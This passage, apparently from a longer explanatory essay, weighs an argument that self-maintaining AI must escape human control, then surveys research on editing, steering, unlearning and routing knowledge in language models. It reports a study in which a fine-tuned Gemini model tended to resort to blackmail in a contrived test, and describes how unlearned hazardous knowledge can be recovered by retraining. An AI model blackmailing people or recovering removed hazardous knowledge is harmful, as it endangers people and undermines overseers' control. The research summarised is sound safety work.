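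Ellen replies that correcting a flipped bit is easy because there is a correct value to compare it with. There is no such reference for a neural network's false statements or for the combined effects of thousands of automated factories. A system that keeps learning also changes on purpose, so a checker cannot simply reject every difference. Ellen is right that checking for copying errors is not enough, because exact copying preserves harmful habits as faithfully as useful ones. But engineers have other options, such as letting a system learn in one place and testing each new version before copying it anywhere else.

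Another objection is that evolution needs a population, and a single AI in charge of everything would have no rivals. Ellen answers that even a single system consists of many connected components that it must replace. The human body partly supports this answer, since its cells vary and multiply, and cancer is a case of selection among them. But bodies usually keep such selection in check for decades, even though no part of the body tracks every effect of every cell.

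That example also counts against the fourth premise. A controller only has to limit the variations that are both harmful and heritable. It doesn't have to follow all of a system's effects, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without following each molecule of air. Ellen says that temperature and pressure are misleadingly easy cases, since a self-maintaining system would depend on countless subtler conditions. Ellen may be right, but how many of these a controller must manage, and how many it could, are empirical questions. Another critic similarly said that some minds in some worlds would succeed at this and others would fail. Ellen insists that the possible effects will always exceed what a controller can handle, and asks critics to prove otherwise. But Ellen is the one claiming that control is impossible, and so bears at least as much of the burden of proof.

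Ellen's critic also expected deliberate engineering to outpace selection, because an AI that understood the danger could redesign its parts, move most of its industry to other planets, or shut itself down. Ellen responds that design is faster but less thorough. Engineers produced cameras much more quickly than evolution produced eyes, but a camera does not heal or clean itself. Ellen also says that expecting an AI to act to protect people assumes the control that is in dispute. That objection is fair, but an argument for inevitable extinction also has to rule out such an AI without assuming that control fails.

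The remaining objection is that selection of this kind, even if unavoidable, might be too weak to have any noticeable effect before the sun dies. Ellen cites an estimate by Forrest Landry, Ellen's mentor, that it would destroy ecosystems in less than 500 years. The reasons are that machines would start with working functions instead of from scratch, that code spreads faster than genes, that factories can make parts in days or months, and that the Earth is far from the conditions machines need, so they would have more to change. These are reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals, but they don't establish a rate. The 500 years are a guess without figures for how often useful variations arise, how reliably new parts inherit them, and how many a controller misses. Ellen has acknowledged that the calculation still has to be done.

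## Inspecting, editing and removing what a network has learned

The last step of the five-step argument is that methods of explanation and control that presuppose a software layer fail on trained networks. The weights of an ordinary language model do form a software layer, so the argument does not establish its conclusion. But the conclusion might still be true, because nobody can read most of what the weights do. Ellen's claim that control is impossible concerns machines that maintain themselves. With present models, how far people can check or change the model itself depends on what they are trying to do.

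### Which software practices carry over

Engineers can manage weights in all the ways they manage program files. They can copy the weights exactly and calculate a fingerprint, a short number that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file does. A hospital that has tested a model can use the fingerprint to check that a supplier has not swapped in a different version. If an update makes the model worse, the hospital can load the old file and recover exactly the model it had. Deleting every copy of the file erases everything the model learned.

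None of this requires understanding the weights. But these practices apply to the whole model at once, and a matching fingerprint shows only that a model is the one that passed the tests, not that it will behave well on untested inputs.

Other practices depend on a program's division into parts. A reviewer can read the source code of a payroll program, find the function that calculates tax and correct it, knowing that the rest of the program uses only the function's result. Weights have no source code, and a neuron that makes "John" more likely may help with many unrelated facts. To prove a module correct, an engineer also needs an exact statement of what it should do. That statement is easy to write for the five-unit "exclusive or" network, which has only four possible inputs. Nobody can write one for answering history questions truthfully, or test every possible question.

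The losses are different if the learned state is tied to one device, as in Hinton's mortal computation.

| Practice | Weights on digital chips | Learned state tied to one device |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Exact | Only by training another device to imitate the first |
| Fingerprinting | Reliable | Unreliable, because analogue readings vary |
| Restoring an old version | Exact | Only on the same device, if its components have not changed |
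| Deleting | Complete if no copies remain | Complete once someone destroys the device |
| Reviewing the source | No source, though people can read some neurons | Harder still, because physical quirks also matter |
| Patching one function | Possible, often with side effects | Possible, but each device needs its own patch |
| Proving a module correct | Only for tiny networks or narrow properties | The proof must also cover the physical components |

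Deletion is the one practice that becomes easier on a mortal device, because nobody can have kept a working copy.

### Changing one fact

ROME can change a model's answer about one fact while leaving its answers about similar facts mostly unchanged. But *KLOD* (2026), a paper on keeping edits local, reviews studies in which models lost earlier edits and became worse at reasoning and answering questions as edits accumulated.

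Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to models with about 7 billion weights. In three of the five combinations of model and editing method, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell to between 21% and 28%, close to the 25% or so expected from guessing. The standard tests of editing missed this damage, because the models gave the new answer for every edited fact and the usual check on neighbouring facts showed nothing wrong.

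Editing can do less obvious damage even when the exam score holds up. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once, reduced one model's score only from 62.75% to 60.5%. Anand tested the model on 174 unedited facts, using passages that agreed or disagreed with the answer it had learned. Before the edits, the model's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether it had chosen correctly between that answer and the passage. Afterwards it was a much worse guide, and the error rate, averaged over different confidence cut-offs, rose by about 10 percentage points. Random damage to the weights raised this average by about 9 points, but only when it was severe enough to cut the exam score to 37%.

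In a further test, a search system supplied the documents, and accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4%. Anand had given every question a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use. MEMIT had changed five layers, and none of the five changes caused much of the drop alone. Removing any one of them undid about half of it, so an engineer could not have traced the drop to a single faulty change.

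An edit can also change a network's answer without replacing the old fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for positions in an edited table where setting the weights to zero would bring back old answers. They tested three models with two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, and found one set of positions for each combination, usually covering no more than 10% of the table. When they zeroed those positions for edits not used in the search, the old answer became more probable than the new one in 68–82% of cases.

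The chosen positions carried no information about those facts, so the old answers must have come from the remaining weights. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edited layer adds an exaggerated signal, which later layers attend to too strongly. In GPT-2 XL, the true answers had an average probability of 4.5% before editing, while the false ones had 87% after editing with ROME. This may also explain why edits often fail to carry over to related facts. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might still recommend it for a trip to Seattle.

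Some newer methods do much less harm. *EngramEdit* (2026) uses a model with a lookup memory that holds separate lists of numbers for short sequences of words, and it changes only those lists. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) teaches a model each change through stories and practice in reasoning. It reports no loss on MMLU and only modest fading of earlier edits. Anand's results are a reason to test both methods with more than exams before trusting them, but they do not show that every method must cause the same damage.

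### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, apply this to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. The vector is the difference between the average activations from responses that show the trait and the average from responses that do not.

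Suppose there are two neurons, and their average activations are (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 2) without it. The persona vector is the difference, (2, −1). If the activations at some token are (2, 2), subtracting half of the vector gives (1, 2.5), which is closer to the average without the trait. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and developers can also use the vector to monitor how strongly the trait is present. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the model returns to normal as soon as the steering stops.

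How much steering harms a model's performance depends on the method and how strongly it is applied. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which moderate steering lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points, though strong steering made the text noticeably worse. Steering hardly changed the model's behaviour on some inputs, and on others it shifted the behaviour in the opposite direction. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that exam scores fell as researchers steered more strongly towards the concept "evil".

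In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one steering method kept Llama-3.3-70B within about 3 points of its original MMLU score. Another lowered the score by 16 points when used to make the model more honest, because it "corrected" neutral text as if it were dishonest. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) limits activations along one direction instead of always adding to them. In its case studies, this reduced harmful replies in conversations where the model had drifted from its usual character.

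Steering towards one safety goal can also affect others. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured 990 possible side effects of this kind across three models and five methods. Of these, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 showed no change. The harmful changes were also larger, accounting for 84.3% of the sum of the squared changes. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), each existing benchmark covers only some of the possible side effects.

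*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) builds a table of how much steering each behaviour changes every other behaviour. A developer could use such a table to choose a change whose side effects are acceptable, much as doctors prescribe drugs that act on more than one organ. Steering would still be less precise than correcting one function in a payroll program.

### Hidden or removed

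A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes between suppressing an answer, weakening the knowledge inside the model, and removing that knowledge, and it classes most gradient-based unlearning methods as suppression. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that methods that act only while the model is running preserve general ability but may leave the underlying representation intact.

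Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and a developer had trained a model on that date and then made the model forget it. If unlearning removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those of a model that learned and forgot 1948. The weights and the date then have zero mutual information. The eight-unit memory passes this test, because subtracting p1's contributions leaves the same weights whatever p1 was.

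Deeb and Roger tested indirectly whether a large model still stores facts it has been made to forget, since nobody can rerun history with a different date to check directly. They made a model forget a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on some of them, and asked it about the others. Learning the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so if the model could answer the other questions again, those facts must still have been stored in it.

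One study tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts from the model's original training, the retrained models were at least 88% as accurate as a model that had received the same retraining without any unlearning. Even when one method was applied strongly enough to reduce the model's score on other questions to 25%, retraining recovered most of the years the model had been made to forget.

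Invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught the model just before unlearning were a partial exception. For two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy. Tests that use freshly taught material may therefore make unlearning look better than it is. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that failing to recover a fact does not prove that it is gone, because if each fact were hidden in a different way, retraining on some facts might not reveal the rest.

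Later work mostly supports their conclusion. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that knowledge a model seemed to have forgotten when asked single questions could return when it was asked to reconsider its answer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that unlearned knowledge can return because existing methods mainly change the strongest directions in a model's activations, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes made by a method that also used weaker directions were harder to reverse.

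*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests another option, which is to train a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of a model that has unlearned something. Hinton complained that imitation is a slow way to pass knowledge between mortal devices. Its inefficiency is useful here, because the new network has little opportunity to learn anything that remains in the old model but does not appear in its outputs.

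### Whether it helps to know the location

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning methods change the weights that store the knowledge to be removed. To control where that knowledge was stored, they trained models on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups, and let each group's details change only its own 5% of the eligible weights. These weights were scattered at random through nearly all of the models' layers.

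They then applied several unlearning methods to half of the groups and scored how well each method's changes picked out the weights that had learned those details. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in a model with about a billion weights, the best ordinary method scored 0.515, though it was very good at stopping the model from giving the addresses.

For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple unlearning method the list of weights. The method scored 0.915, did less damage to other abilities than the best ordinary method, and let the fewest addresses resurface after further training. However, the best ordinary method resisted recovery equally well for phone and driving licence numbers.

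This matters for the argument about control because the successful method needed only a list of the weights where training had put the information. It had no explanation of what those weights did, and they were so scattered that no reader would have recognised them as a module. Existing models come without such a list, but a developer can create one during training by controlling which weights each example can change.

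### Giving knowledge a place during training

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general way to do this. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the learning signal in backpropagation by a mask that depends on the training example. In a simplified case, a sentence about viruses would normally raise weight A by 0.4 and weight B by 0.2. With a mask of 1 for A and 0 for B, A still rises by 0.4 but B stays the same.

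To remove a topic, Cloud and colleagues use three steps:

1. Expand: add spare neurons to some layers before training.
2. Route: train on all the text, but direct what the network learns from selected words on the topic towards the spare neurons.
3. Ablate: delete the spare neurons, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

They also tried to confine knowledge of virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the neurons at first raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then briefly repaired the model and retrained it on two biology examples to see what would come back. The removal proved selective but far from complete. The loss was still 0.18 higher on biology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary text, so the typical probability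 of the correct next token was about 17% lower for biology and 3% lower for ordinary text.

The effect remained almost as large when Cloud and colleagues excluded the 20 routed tokens from the measurement. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream, and related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with it too. They call this absorption. Once some part of the network is good at a topic, it helps with other text on that topic, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

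Selective gradient masking, from researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and their colleagues, is a stricter version. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia:

1. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology.
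2. When an article had a biology label, the whole network processed it, but only the reserved weights could change.
3. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
4. They trained normally on the remaining articles, which might contain some unlabelled biology.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

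The final model was worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles, probably because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain biology. Its general ability was slightly lower than an unmodified model's, by about as much as 5% less training would cause. It needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain the unmodified model's level in biology, whereas a model that had unlearned biology by a leading conventional method needed only 13 million.

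Shilov and colleagues measured absorption more directly by removing Spanish from a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on about one million Spanish tokens. Leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

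*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules. One model, with 800 million weights, had a module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Turning modules on or off gives 16 combinations from one training run, so a company could turn the virology module on for a virus laboratory and off for everyone else. The selected abilities stayed good when several modules were on at once. In experiments on models with up to 5 billion weights, the gap between kept and removed abilities grew with model size.

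These methods restore part of what an engineer loses by having weights instead of source code. The modules have known boundaries, and removing one mostly leaves the others intact, although nobody can read what is inside. But developers have to choose the topics before training, and some topics cannot be separated cleanly because much of what helps someone make a vaccine also helps them make a weapon. Roland and colleagues do not yet know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

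### Leaving the material out

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is never to train on it. O'Brien and colleagues studied this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Shilov and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist attempts to restore the missing knowledge better than models that have unlearned it. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the weights cannot depend on a fact that was not in the training text, unless the model can infer it from other facts.

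Filtering can be done without access to the inside of the network, but it requires a good way to recognise the material. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for hazardous biology caught 98% of the hazardous material, but only 44% of what it removed was hazardous, and it discarded over 8% of the training data. A developer who wants several versions of a model must also train each one separately, whereas Roland and colleagues got five versions with the compute needed to train one.

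Routing has an even bigger advantage over filtering when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their text, then measured how much ordinary training would have produced the same performance on the subjects they wanted to remove. The filtered model was as good as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while their modular model was only as good as one 60% of the way through. Neither approach stops a user from putting the missing information in the prompt.

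### When filtering fails to remove a behaviour

A habit, unlike a fact, may not come from particular documents. After the main training on text, developers usually train a model on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* found that most of the safety-relevant behaviour in its Gemini models came from the main training and SFT together. Even so, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from June 2026, reports that deleting example answers that show an unwanted behaviour often works surprisingly badly as a way to remove it.

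The researchers took Gemini 3 Flash before any fine-tuning and trained it on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model. When a newer Gemini model had written the answers, Gemini 3 Flash often doubted that the year was really 2026 and tended to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. Both behaviours largely disappeared when the researchers used the original answers from Olmo's data, which other companies' models had written.

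The important prompts for the confusion about dates were the 734 for which either Gemini's answer or the one from Olmo's data mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts produced the confusion. Using the answers from Olmo's data for those prompts, and Gemini's for all the others, prevented it. But deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect. The results were the same for blackmail, where the important prompts were 540 that involved role-play.

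The researchers considered seven explanations without settling on one. The examples left after filtering may contain milder versions of the behaviour that the filter missed, or they may imply a general character that includes the behaviour. Another explanation was subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's answers even though the answers don't visibly express it. Anthropic found that this fails when the two models are built on different base models. The two Gemini models had different starting weights, which counts against this explanation.

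A third behaviour, expressing negative emotion after repeated criticism, depended much less on which model had written the answers, so the same remedy may not work for every trait. Still, the experiments on dates and role-play suggest that replacing examples is more effective than filtering them out, because a replacement shows the model what to do instead of leaving it to rely on everything else it has learned. The researchers did not have to find any weights responsible for the behaviour, but they did have to retrain the model.
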